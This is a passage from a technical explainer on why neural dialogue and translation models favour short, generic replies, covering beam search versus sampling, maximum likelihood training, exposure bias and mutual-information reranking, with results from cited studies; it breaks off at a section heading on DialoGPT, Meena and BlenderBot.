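They measured the output's length, word rarity and entropy. Word rarity is the average negative logarithm of how often each word occurs in the training data, so a lower figure means more common words. Entropy measures how widely the output spreads over the vocabulary, so a lower figure means the output repeats the same words more often. Both scales are logarithmic, so a drop of 1 is large. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on 221,000 exchanges from film scripts.

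| Text | Words | Share of human length | Word rarity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, human | 14.40 | 100% | 8.79 | 8.91 |
| Dialogue, model | 11.70 | 81.3% | 8.08 | 7.92 |
| Translation, human | 21.47 | 100% | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Translation model, no shuffling | 21.24 | 98.9% | 11.1 | 9.98 |
| 25% shuffled | 21.02 | 97.9% | 10.9 | 9.81 |
| 50% shuffled | 20.73 | 96.6% | 10.8 | 9.66 |
| 75% shuffled | 19.89 | 92.6% | 10.6 | 9.39 |
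| 100% shuffled | 15.88 | 74.0% | 9.34 | 4.46 |

All three measures fall at every step, so the translation model developed the same faults as the dialogue model. Since only the pairing of the sentences changed, the pairing must be the cause.

With up to 75% of the pairs shuffled, the changes are modest, and the shortening is much smaller than in the dialogue model. The email example suggests why. Even at 75%, a quarter of the training pairs still support the correct translation, while the rest are spread over millions of unrelated sentences. The correct translation therefore tends to remain the most likely output, as "Yes" does for the question about 3pm. Consistent with this, BLEU falls only from 27.2 to 17.2. When all the pairs are shuffled, the English sentence carries no information about the German one, so the model can only produce what is common overall, and BLEU falls almost to zero.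 Real conversation lies somewhere between these cases, because replies depend on messages only loosely.

Wei and colleagues claim only that many plausible replies "could be one cause" of short and meaningless output, and they acknowledge that translation data can't reproduce dialogue exactly. They also report a result they can't explain. Earlier researchers had found that a translation network's hidden state tracks how far along a sentence is, which helps the network stop at the right length. Wei and colleagues found that this tracking was poor in the dialogue model and got worse in translation with partial shuffling. At 100% shuffling it recovered almost completely, even though the outputs were then at their shortest, so poor tracking can't be the whole reason for short outputs.

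### How thinly models spread their probability

Stahlberg and colleagues compared two natural tasks, which avoids the artificial shuffling. They found that beam search reliably reaches the mode in grammar correction but not in translation. In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam of four and then dropped sharply as wider beams came closer to the mode, while in grammar correction, quality stayed level beyond a beam of about ten. Both tasks used the same network design, so the design alone can't explain the drop.

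The grammar model concentrated its probability on far fewer candidates than the translation model did. On average, it gave 40% of its probability to a single correction. In one of the two grammar test sets, the ten best candidates covered more than half the probability for about three quarters of the sentences. In translation, even 1,000 candidates reached half the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences. Within translation, sentences with more varied human translations also tended to have less probability in their top 100 candidates (a correlation of −0.53). But grammar correction also differs from translation in that most of a corrected sentence is copied from the input, which makes it easier to predict regardless of how many corrections are acceptable.

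To study the same question, Eikema and Aziz sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and checked whether the beam search output was among them. Their models translated in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. An output with a probability of 0.1% has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so one that never appears is probably rare.

| Test sentences | Beam search output found among 1,000 samples |
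|---|---|
| Held back from the training data, all languages | 54.3–92.2% of sentences |
| Separate test set, German–English pairs | 44.3–49.3% |
| Separate test set, Nepali and Sinhala pairs | 4.8–8.4% |

For Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce and the test texts came from a different field, the model thus assigned a very low probability to nearly every output that a user would have seen. In most of these language pairs, all 1,000 samples were different for more than 80% of the test sentences. The empty translation appeared in the samples for 2.8% to 33.3% of inputs, depending on the language pair and the test set, and for those inputs it appeared only about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples.

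Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is close to arbitrary when it holds so little probability, and that many criticisms of maximum likelihood training apply to the search for the mode rather than to the training itself. In their tests, samples from the models resembled human translations in length and word choice more closely than beam search output did, which suggests that the models had learned the overall patterns well.

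In their results, single random samples trailed beam search by up to 14.4 points on METEOR, another score for similarity to a human translation. It worked better to draw 30 samples and keep the one most similar to the others on average, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Averaged over all languages in the separate test sets, this method scored 28.8, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. Different wordings of the same meaning raise each other's average similarity, so the method would no longer favor one "Thanks!" over ten ways to accept a 3pm meeting.

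### Evidence from newer models

All of these models are old. The translation and dialogue systems date from 2017 to 2022, and LLaMA-7B, the largest model in the exact searches, came out in 2023. No one appears to have published an exact search on a current assistant. Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold the next-token probabilities such a search needs, so outsiders could hardly run one.

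Wide beams still have a poor reputation. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beams of three to five typically work better than greedy decoding but that quality declines beyond a certain width, though its evidence for the decline rests on experiments from 2017 and 2019. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search for translation and summaries but not for dialogue and stories, where the right length varies more.

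Post-training has probably narrowed the gap between the most likely reply and a randomly sampled one. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens as a model writes. In the Llama models they tested, post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. With so few options left, most methods of choosing a token will pick the same one.

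Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions by switching from cautious sampling to sampling from the full distribution. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 78.0% to 63.5% before post-training, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% after it. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 63.0% to 50.5% even after post-training. A narrow distribution can still be a bad one, because if post-training concentrates the probability on a stock phrase, sampling will produce that phrase nearly every time too.

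Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable answers are more likely to be correct in newer open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3. Across different questions in a test, more probable answers were usually correct more often, presumably because models assign higher probabilities to their answers to easy questions. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on a set of mathematics problems, where it was positive. Changing the decoding method or its settings to get more probable answers did not reliably raise accuracy.

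*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar limit in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Very improbable answers were usually wrong, but above a certain level, probability became a worse guide to quality. The paper therefore recommends using probability to filter out bad answers instead of maximising it. Both studies used tasks whose answers a program or another model can mark as right or wrong. Open-ended conversation, where the older models did worst, has not been tested in this way.

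## What maximum likelihood asks for and what it leaves out

The ideal result of maximum likelihood training is a copy of how often people say things, and the formula for the average loss shows what any departure from it costs. Write P(r) for the share of people who send a reply r and Q(r) for the model's probability. Over many recorded replies, the average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ P(r) ln Q(r) = −Σ P(r) ln P(r) + Σ P(r) ln [P(r)/Q(r)]

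The first term on the right is the entropy of people's replies, which measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) therefore treats maximum likelihood training as minimising this divergence.

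Suppose 60% of people answer a question with "Yes" and 40% with "No". A model with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 10% has a loss of 0.98, and the difference of 0.31 is the divergence between its probabilities and people's. A model that gave "Yes" 100% would have an infinite loss as soon as one person answered "No". The objective therefore penalises a model for giving a common reply more probability than its share of the data. If a program still outputs "Yes" every time, either the decoding is responsible or the model did not learn the probabilities in the data.

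### A model that cannot tell a partner from a boss

A model can only match the data as far as its input allows. Suppose 10% of emails come from partners, 30% of the replies to partners are "I love you", and nobody writes this to anyone else. A model that receives no information about the relationship, and finds no hint of it in the text, does best by averaging:

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.03

The blind model gives "I love you" a probability of 3% for everyone, including the boss. That figure is wrong for every email, since the true rates are 30% and 0%, but any other single figure would raise the loss. If we count only whether the reply is "I love you" or something else, the blind model's average loss is 0.135 per email, compared with 0.061 for a model that is given the relationship. More training on the same kind of input can't close this gap.

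Hints in the text change the weights in the average. If half of all emails that read "Landed safely, see you tomorrow" come from partners, the best estimate for "I love you" rises to 15%, even when the sender is a client. Both this estimate and the earlier one are higher than the 0.5% for each specific reply to the vague email.

Dialogue models show the same averaging over speakers. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes a model that may answer "how old are you?" with "23", "27" or "40", all of which occur in its training data. The subtitle model of Vinyals and Le answered "i'm a lawyer" when asked about its job and "i'm a doctor" when asked what it did. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), Li, Galley and Brockett gave a Twitter model a list of learned numbers for each speaker, and in one version also for the person addressed. Perplexity fell and human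 judges found the answers more consistent, which is consistent with the missing identity having been part of the problem. Galetzka and colleagues conclude more generally that a model needs private information about the speaker it stands in for, because the visible conversation is not enough to determine a suitable reply.

### What the loss does not measure

Vinyals and Le wrote in 2015 that their model worked "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". People usually talk to exchange information over several turns, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts the next reply, regardless of how useful that reply is.

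The loss also doesn't depend on how bad a wrong reply would be. Suppose the recorded reply to the boss's email is "See you at ten", and the model gives that reply a probability of 20%. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, however the model divides the other 80%. Moving three percentage points from "Will do" to "I love you" doesn't change the loss on this email. The shift affects the total loss only through other emails to which people did send one of those two replies.

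The objective also includes no signal of the model's own uncertainty. An "I don't know" in the training data reflects what its writer didn't know, and the model learns only how often people use the phrase after similar messages. In Vinyals and Le's transcripts, the subtitle model gave its name as Julia and its year of birth as 1977. It had neither, but film characters nearly always know both, so "I don't know" is an improbable reply to such questions. Asked about legs, the same model answered "four, i think" for a cat, "three, i think" for a spider and "eight" for a centipede. It hedged one right answer and one wrong one, but not its worst error. These few examples can't show how often this happens, and "I don't know" probably does become more likely after hard questions. But its likelihood would then depend on what people tend not to know, which can differ greatly from what the model hasn't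 learned.

### Whether training reaches its target

All of this would hold even for a model that matched the data as closely as its input allowed. Some researchers argue that real training also makes models produce stock replies more often than they appear in the data.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, split the loss on a reply y to a message x into a part for choosing the words and a part for ordering them:

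−log p(y | x) = −log p(S(y) | x) − log p(y | S(y), x)

Here S(y) is the set of words in the reply without their order. Wu and colleagues give the example message "I would add Metropolis to the list", with six replies about the film. Words like "I" and "film" recur across the replies, while "background" and "director" occur once each. To fit all six, a model has to give the recurring words the highest probability, and the more different replies a message has, the less probability any one of them can get. Wu and colleagues also derive that, for replies other than stock replies, the ordering part depends almost entirely on the words already chosen rather than on the message, so training on it teaches the model grammar.

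The derivation needs strong assumptions. It treats the words of a reply as independent of one another given the message, although "Sounds" and "good" go together. It sets each word's probability at about 0.1 divided by its frequency rank, and it assumes that an ordinary reply fits exactly as many messages as a message has replies. In the paper's data from the Chinese site Douban, 70% of training messages had only one recorded reply, so the competing replies must come mostly from similar messages. A model that copied the data faithfully would also give frequent words a high probability, so the word-selection argument is better at explaining the training target than at explaining why a model would miss it.

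Their experiment bears more directly on training. They trained one network on about 6 million message-reply pairs, then trained another with an added penalty whenever the real reply was not sufficiently more probable than a randomly drawn one. They also tried re-ranking the first network's candidate replies without retraining it. Three people rated the results for 100 messages.

| Method | Unusable | Acceptable, including stock replies | Informative |
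|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.46% | 20.52% | 27.02% |
| Ordinary training, re-ranked output | 51.88% | 19.92% | 28.20% |
| Training with the penalty | 48.20% | 15.38% | 36.42% |
| Penalty and re-ranked output | 47.40% | 18.75% | 33.85% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in learning and not in the search for an output. Their evidence against search is weak because it comes from only one re-ranking method. However, the penalty also lowered perplexity from 110.0 to 85.6, so the ordinary network clearly did not fit the data as well as it could have. It may have needed longer training or better regularization.

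Another proposed distortion is over-confidence, where a model puts too much probability on too few tokens. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) plotted a dialogue model's ten most probable tokens at each step of its reply to a single message. The top probability kept growing along the reply, and the model began to repeat itself, which they call a snowball effect. One message is very little evidence, and growing confidence is not necessarily an error, since even a perfect model would give "know" a probability close to 1 after "I don't". Demonstrating over-confidence requires comparing the model's probabilities with how often people use those tokens in the same context.

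*Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reports that "I" was the first word of 14% of the replies in the training data but 72% to 74% of the model's replies. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the way training adds up losses. If every token has about the same average loss, a token that occurs a hundred times as often as another contributes a hundred times as much to the total, and so dominates the adjustments to the model.

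Greedy decoding could explain the gap between 14% and 72%. Under greedy decoding, a model that gave "I" a probability of exactly 14% after every message, and every other word less, would open all of its replies with "I". Counting the first words of randomly sampled replies would show whether the gap comes from the decoding or from the model's probabilities. Models also learn to match the frequency of common tokens because those tokens have more weight in training. If training halves the weight of "I" relative to all other words, the probability that minimizes the loss drops from 14% to about 7.5%, so this remedy trains the model to underestimate how often "I" occurs in the data.

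The changed target produced better conversation. Starting from an ordinarily trained model, Jiang and colleagues continued training with lower weights for the tokens it overused. On film subtitles, distinct word pairs rose from 8.63% to 20.47% of tokens, although further ordinary training in smaller batches alone raised them to 14.16%. On Twitter conversations, raters preferred the reweighted model's reply in 38.6% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 21.5%. Reweighting from the start of training gave no consistent benefit, and Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because tokens do not have equal average losses that early.

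A cleaner test for over-confidence compares a model's loss on human text with the entropy of the text it samples. The two should be equal when Q equals P, because the divergence is then zero. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, made this comparison for four families of models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems. Before post-training, the sampled text had too much entropy, so these models were under-confident. Post-training on instructions lowered the entropy, and in some of the largest models it ended up too low. The test used long texts rather than short replies, and the models differ greatly from those of 2018, but the results don't support the idea that maximum likelihood makes models over-confident in general.

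### Training only on what people wrote

In training, a model continues human text, but in use it continues its own output. Many researchers suspect that this mismatch, called exposure bias, causes errors to build up. One odd token creates a context unlike the training data, which makes the next prediction worse and further odd tokens more likely.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that if a model's average error per step is ε on human-written contexts, its total error over T steps lies between Tε, when errors do not compound, and T²ε, when they compound as much as possible. They had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings to as many as 512 tokens, and used a version trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for human writers. Total error grew almost with the square of the length. The model accumulated 61% more error than it would have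 without compounding when it used greedy decoding, 70% more with beam search and 39% more with sampling. Perplexity correlated almost perfectly with error per step (0.9997) but poorly with accumulated error (0.40).

In an earlier study, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a much smaller effect from exposure bias. They let a model trained on Wikipedia continue either human text or its own, and compared the next 20 tokens. If exposure bias were serious, human text should have helped a lot. Human raters scored the continuations of human text only about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the context, and neither gap grew clearly as the earlier text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. When the researchers shuffled the words of the earlier text, the output got worse at first but recovered as the model went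 on. They also point out that the divergence applies to the same distribution that sampling draws from, so a perfectly trained model would have no exposure bias and any harm must come from imperfect training.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues sampled short passages, whereas the other study found its largest excess errors with greedy decoding and beam search over much longer ones. For long sampled text, the evidence favours some accumulation of errors. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy per word drifted upwards as GPT-2 and an older recurrent network wrote, whereas it would stay level for a perfectly calibrated model. Cao and colleagues found the same drift in text of up to 1,024 tokens, and larger models were hardly better on prose. At the rate of improvement they consider typical, cutting the error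 tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

Errors in generated text are not necessarily independent of one another. If every token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the text, only 37% of 100-token texts and 0.004% of 1,000-token texts would survive. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the independence assumption does not hold for models that can look back over their own output, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes drop partway through a text.

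Exposure bias is a weak explanation for stock replies, whichever side is right. A model chooses the first token of a reply before it has any of its own output to condition on, and choosing "I" or "Thanks" already makes a stock reply much more likely.

Scheduled sampling, a popular remedy, replaces some of the human tokens in training with the model's own, while the human reply still supplies the next token to predict. Huszár proved that the best model under this training no longer matches the data. Suppose half of all replies are "Yes please" and half are "No thanks". If the model's own token always replaces the first word, the second word to predict no longer depends on the first word the model sees. The best model then gives "Yes thanks" and "No please", which nobody writes, a probability of 25% each.

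### Three diagnoses

Explanations for stock replies tend to blame the objective, the choice of output or the data. Different observations would support each.

| Diagnosis | What goes wrong | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | A faithful copy of human replies is not what users need | Random draws from a well-fitted model are unhelpful too, and training for another goal helps with the same data and decoding |
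| Wrong way of choosing outputs | The copy is good, but its most probable reply is untypical | Random draws are as varied as human replies, while beam search returns stock phrases |
| Contaminated data | Text that does not belong in the data reaches the output | Removing that text and retraining cures the fault, with the same objective and decoding |

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) blames the traditional objective, the likelihood of the reply given the message. But according to Jiang and de Rijke, the proposed replacement is used to rank candidates from a beam search of width 200. The main model's training stays the same, so the method's success would support the second diagnosis at least as much as the first.

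Huszár does blame the training objective, but for a different fault. When a model can't match the data exactly, the usual divergence heavily penalises leaving out things people write and only lightly penalises adding things nobody writes. That would explain strange samples, and it fits the excess entropy that Cao and colleagues measured. Huszár's ideal is the divergence in the opposite direction, which tends to concentrate a model on the largest group of similar outputs. In email, that could well mean more replies of "Thanks". The reweighted training of Jiang and colleagues is better evidence against the ordinary objective, because raters preferred the replies it produced.

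The argument that decoding causes these failures relies on experiments that change how outputs are chosen without changing the model. On a scale where 0 means that no four-token sequence recurs, Arora and colleagues measured repetition of 0.90 with greedy decoding, 0.81 with beam search and 0.19 with sampling, against 0.03 in human text. Decoding therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the repetition. For stock replies, the closest evidence is that translation models' samples resemble human text more than their beam search output does.

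Contamination explains "Sent from my iPhone", and Yoshida and colleagues' proof shows how little contamination can make the mode a bad output. Contamination doesn't explain "I love you", which people wrote and presumably meant. Deleting that phrase from the data would also remove it from conversations between partners, where it is appropriate, and the next most common phrase could take its place.

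Even with sampling, the blind model would suggest "I love you" for about 3% of emails from the boss, because that is the correct average when its input doesn't identify the sender.

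## Making replies depend on the message

A program can detect a stock reply by comparing how probable the reply is after a particular message with how probable it is in general. "Thanks!" is common after almost everything, so the message barely changes its probability. Smart Reply's penalty on common replies used this comparison. Li and colleagues worked out the same idea in their 2015 paper on diversity and tested it on dialogue models that could write any reply rather than choose from an approved list.

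### How dull the ordinary model was

One of their models was trained on film subtitles, in which 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". Yet 32% of the model's replies were one of four strings: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about" or "I don't think that is a good idea".

The figures 0.45 and 32 count different things, so their ratio of about seventy doesn't measure how much the model exaggerated the phrase. The 0.45 figure covers every sentence that contains "I don't know", including ones like "I don't know where he went". The 32 figure covers four complete replies, two of which don't contain the phrase. The model very probably overused all four, but a fair comparison would need the share of training replies that consist of exactly these strings.

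The model's ranking of possible replies to "How old are you?" shows where the better answers placed. Replies with scores closer to zero are more probable.

| Reply | Average log probability |
|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.79 |
| I'm fine. | −1.06 |
| I'm all right. | −1.17 |
| I'm not sure. | −1.17 |
| Twenty-five. | −1.64 |
| Five. | −1.66 |
| Eight. | −1.71 |

Li and colleagues picked the last three by hand from further down the list. The model generated ages, but it divided probability among many of them. The ranking method may also have favoured the stock phrases. If the averages are per token, as seems likely, they favour replies whose later words are easy to predict, such as "know" after "I don't".

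In a random sample of outputs from a second model, trained on Twitter, more complex messages seemed to get duller replies. "How are you doing?" got "I'm good, thanks", while a remark about a song played at the writer's parents' wedding and a message about biscuits both got "I have no idea what you're talking about." This is an impression from examples, since Li and colleagues did not measure how complex the messages were.

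### The mutual-information score

Write S for the message and T for the reply. Their pointwise mutual information compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

The two sides are equal because p(S, T) is p(S) × p(T|S), so p(S) cancels. The result is zero if the message makes no difference to the reply's probability, and positive if the message makes the reply more likely. Li and colleagues add a weight λ that sets the strength of the penalty on common replies:

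score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

At λ = 0 this is the ordinary ranking by probability, and at λ = 1 it is the full mutual information.

Take the email "Thinking of you this week" again, with 180 specific replies at 0.5% each, "Thanks!" at 6% and "I love you" at 4%. Suppose the two stock replies are exactly as common across all emails, while each specific reply has a prior probability of only 0.01%. Add a garbled string, "Surgery well the home", to which the model gives a probability of 0.01% after this message and 0.00001% in general. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

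| Reply | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | −2.81 | −1.41 | 0 |
| "I love you" | −3.22 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Each specific reply | −5.30 | −0.69 | 3.91 |
| Garbled string | −9.21 | −1.15 | 6.91 |

A specific reply overtakes "Thanks!" when λ passes

ln(0.06/0.005) / ln(0.06/0.0001) = 2.48/6.40 ≈ 0.39

At λ = 0.5 the specific replies score highest. At λ = 1 the garbled string scores far higher, because the message makes it a thousand times more probable and a specific reply only fifty times more probable. The garbled string overtakes the specific replies at about λ = 0.57, so in this example only values between 0.39 and 0.57 give a good result. Other messages would have different limits, but the program uses one λ for all of them.

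The score also doesn't depend on which specific reply is true. All 180 tie, so the program would have to pick one arbitrarily, and "Surgery went well" is a worse reply than "Thanks!" for someone who had no surgery.

The score also doesn't supply information that the model lacks. In the earlier example of a model that can't see who sent an email, "I love you" has a probability of 3% overall and 15% after "Landed safely, see you tomorrow". The message makes the phrase five times more likely, so the score favours it even at λ = 1, including when the sender is a client.

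### Two ways to compute the score

Bayes' theorem gives a second form of the score. It states that p(T) = p(T|S) × p(S) / p(S|T). Putting this into the formula gives

score = (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so the program can drop it without changing the ranking. The new quantity, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. Li and colleagues got it from a second network trained on the same pairs with message and reply swapped. "Thanks!" could answer so many messages that it barely helps in guessing which one came before, while "Twenty-five" strongly suggests a question about age.

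Both forms would rank replies identically if the probabilities were exact. In practice, a separate network estimates each probability with its own errors, so the two forms fail differently.

The first form subtracts a language model's score, which penalises fluent text as well as common text. Li and colleagues argue that this should do no harm as long as λ is below 1, because a string that was equally improbable with and without the message would score (1 − λ) log p, so rarer strings would still rank lower. But they found ungrammatical replies that the first network had not scored low enough, much like the garbled string in the table.

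Their remedy was to apply the penalty only to the first γ words of the reply:

log p(T|S) − λ Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), summed over k ≤ γ

The penalty covers only a reply's opening words for two stated reasons. First, those words largely determine the rest, so penalizing them adds the most variety. Second, the message's influence fades as the reply grows, which leaves later words more exposed to the penalty, and the ungrammatical passages did tend to come late. Reducing the penalty gradually worked no better than stopping it suddenly.

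The second form can't guide a word-by-word search, because the program can't compute p(S|T) until the reply is complete. Li and colleagues therefore used an ordinary beam search of width 200 to produce a list of candidates and then re-ranked the list. The candidates are mostly grammatical, because they are probable under the ordinary model, but if they are all dull, re-ranking can only choose the least dull. The second form can also reward copying, because a reply that repeats the message is the best predictor of it. Only the p(T|S) term counts against such a reply.

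Training remained ordinary maximum likelihood in both cases, because retraining for every value of λ would have taken too long. Li and colleagues chose the weights, including a bonus for longer replies, based on how they affected BLEU, which measures word overlap with human text.

### What improved, and by which measure

The Twitter model learned from 23 million conversation excerpts, each with a message, the turn before it and the reply. The test set had 2,114 conversations.

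| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam of 200 | 4.31 | .023 | .107 |
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 4.51 | .032 | .148 |
| First form, with language-model penalty | 4.86 | .033 | .175 |
| Second form, with re-ranking | 5.22 | .051 | .270 |
| Phrase-based translation (Ritter and colleagues) | 3.60 | .098 | .351 |
| The same, re-ranked by neural networks | 4.44 | .101 | .358 |

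Distinct-1 is the number of different words in all the outputs divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words. The second form more than doubled distinct-2. Greedy decoding alone accounts for about a quarter of that increase, which agrees with the translation experiments, where less thorough searches avoided the worst outputs.

Distinct-2 doesn't measure whether a reply fits its message, so random words would score close to 1. The translation systems scored highest on it, but human judges clearly preferred the second form to both. The score also depends on the amount of text. A program that always replies "I love you" produces two different pairs. Over 100 replies its distinct-2 is 2/300, or .0067, and over 1,000 replies it is .00067, although the replies are the same. Comparisons are fair only when the systems answer the same messages at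 similar length.

A further weakness is that replies can differ in wording and be equally uninformative. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that a program could alternate between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" and be diverse without being informative. A program that always answers "I like music" and never "I like jazz" is informative but not diverse.

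BLEU gives no credit to a good reply that shares no wording with the human replies, a severe limitation when a message has so many acceptable answers. All the scores in the table are low. Li and colleagues cite evidence that BLEU correlates reasonably well with human judgement of replies, but Jiang and colleagues cite later evidence that it does not. The test set also favoured specific replies, because its makers chose conversations partly for being interesting.

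Human judges compared pairs of replies to 1,000 messages, with five judges for each pair. They preferred the second form to the ordinary model by a margin of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14) and to greedy decoding by 0.08. The margin is probably the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 0.11 could mean, for example, 45% wins, 34% losses and 21% ties. The advantage is modest, and the judges were told to prefer the more specific reply, so the test partly measured whether the method did what it was built to do. In a separate test without that instruction, judges gave the second form 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but they rated no other system for comparison.

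On subtitles, the first form did better, raising distinct-2 from .0136 to .066 and BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while the second form reached .0303 and 1.44. (The paper gives the second form's BLEU gain as 28.2%, but its scores make it 12.5%.) Li and colleagues explain that the candidate lists for subtitles were dull throughout. With the first form, the top replies to "How old are you?" became "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four", "Long", "Five", "15" and "Eight". Five of the six are ages, though presumably not those of any particular speaker, and "Long" is a mild case of the garbled string.

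Jiang and colleagues later rebuilt both forms and got weaker results. On subtitles, distinct-2 rose from 8.63% to 10.68% with the first form and to 12.19% with the second, but further ordinary training raised it more. On Twitter, the second form lowered it from 17.73% to 15.16%. Human raters preferred Jiang and colleagues' own reweighted model to the second form by 61.9% to 20.9%, a much wider margin than that model's lead over the ordinary one. This suggests indirectly that the mutual-information score had made the replies worse.

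Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method well, and these researchers had only 904,000 Twitter examples. Their explanation is still plausible, because the swapped network had to predict two earlier turns by different people from a single short reply, and unreliable predictions make the ranking unreliable.

### A penalty in one system and a bonus in another

The formula also accounts for something odd in Smart Reply's history. The 2015 version needed a penalty on common replies, and the 2017 version, which learned by comparing replies within a batch, needed a bonus for them. With enough data and large batches, a score trained this way approaches log p(T|S) − log p(T), plus a constant for each message. That is the mutual-information score at λ = 1. Adding a bonus of α log p(T) gives

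log p(T|S) − (1 − α) log p(T)

which is the same score with λ = 1 − α. The two versions of the product started from λ = 0 and λ = 1, and both needed a correction towards the middle.

*Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) describes a similar matching model for Skype's reply suggestions. That model also needed the language-model bonus, which suppresses very specific replies.

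The suggested replies still repeated one another. For "I'm betting on snow tomorrow", the top five were all versions of "I hope so". Mutual information can't fix this, because the message raises the probability of every version alike. Deb and colleagues had the program draw many random values for a hidden variable representing the reply's purpose, and count how often each candidate scored highest. Sets with at least two equivalent suggestions fell from 31.7% to 19.9%, while unsuitable suggestions rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%. Clicks in the live product rose by 5%.

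### Changing the loss, the data, the context or the length

Li and colleagues' score is applied only when the program chooses an output. Zhang and colleagues object that the model therefore never learns to write informative replies, and they moved mutual information into training. Their model writes a reply, a second network predicts the message from that reply, and the model gets a higher reward when the prediction is better. The second network can end up predicting the same message for every reply, so they trained the two networks in both directions at once. To encourage variety, they added a third network that compared generated replies with human ones. They report gains in both informativeness and diversity, but their training procedure is much more complicated than the penalties of Wu and colleagues or the reweighted loss of Jiang and colleagues.

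In *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018), Baheti, Ritter and colleagues left training unchanged and added two terms to the decoding score. One rewards a reply for sharing the message's topics and the other for resembling it in meaning. Human judges found the replies richer in content than those of Li and colleagues' second form and about as plausible. But a reply can resemble a message without answering it. When a character introduces himself as Han Solo, captain of the vessel, and asks who is in charge, the program replies that it is Captain Kirk, commander of the ship. It answers "here's your jacket!" with "you can stick your shirt in it!", whereas the second form gave a fitting reply, "i don't want it!"

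Developers can also remove pairs with stock replies from the training data. In the email example, deleting every "Thanks!" leaves "I love you" as the most likely reply, at about 4.3%. Deleting that as well leaves each specific reply at about 0.56%, and any other phrase more common than that would become the most likely reply. The filter therefore has to catch a whole class of replies. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csáky, Purgai and Recski (2019) measured how varied the messages before each reply were and removed replies that followed too many different messages. A model trained on the filtered data doesn't learn to reply "Thanks!" even where it is the right answer.

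Specificity training avoids that loss by keeping the stock replies in the data. See et al. (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, labelled each training reply by how rare its words were and gave the model the label along with the conversation. The model learns to associate stock replies with a low-rarity label, and the developer can choose a higher one when the model is in use. Word rarity is only a rough measure of relevance, because a reply full of rare words may have nothing to do with the message.

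Adding context addresses the cause more directly when the model is missing information. If the context includes the recipient's surgery on Tuesday, the model no longer has to split probability between "Surgery went well" and 179 alternatives. A persona, which is a short description of the speaker, similarly narrows the likely answers to questions about age or work. Galetzka and colleagues define a generic reply as one that fits many contexts equally well, and propose measuring this by dividing its probability in the present context by its probability in randomly chosen others. In the email example, this ratio is 1 for "Thanks!" and 50 for a specific reply. Adding context changes the numerator of the ratio, whereas Li and colleagues' score only makes better use of the existing ratio.

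A minimum reply length is the crudest remedy. The program sets the probability of the end marker to zero until the reply has, say, 20 tokens, so it can't stop after "I don't know". It can still continue with something equally empty, and the minimum also lengthens replies that should usually be short, such as the answer to a question about someone's age.

### DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot

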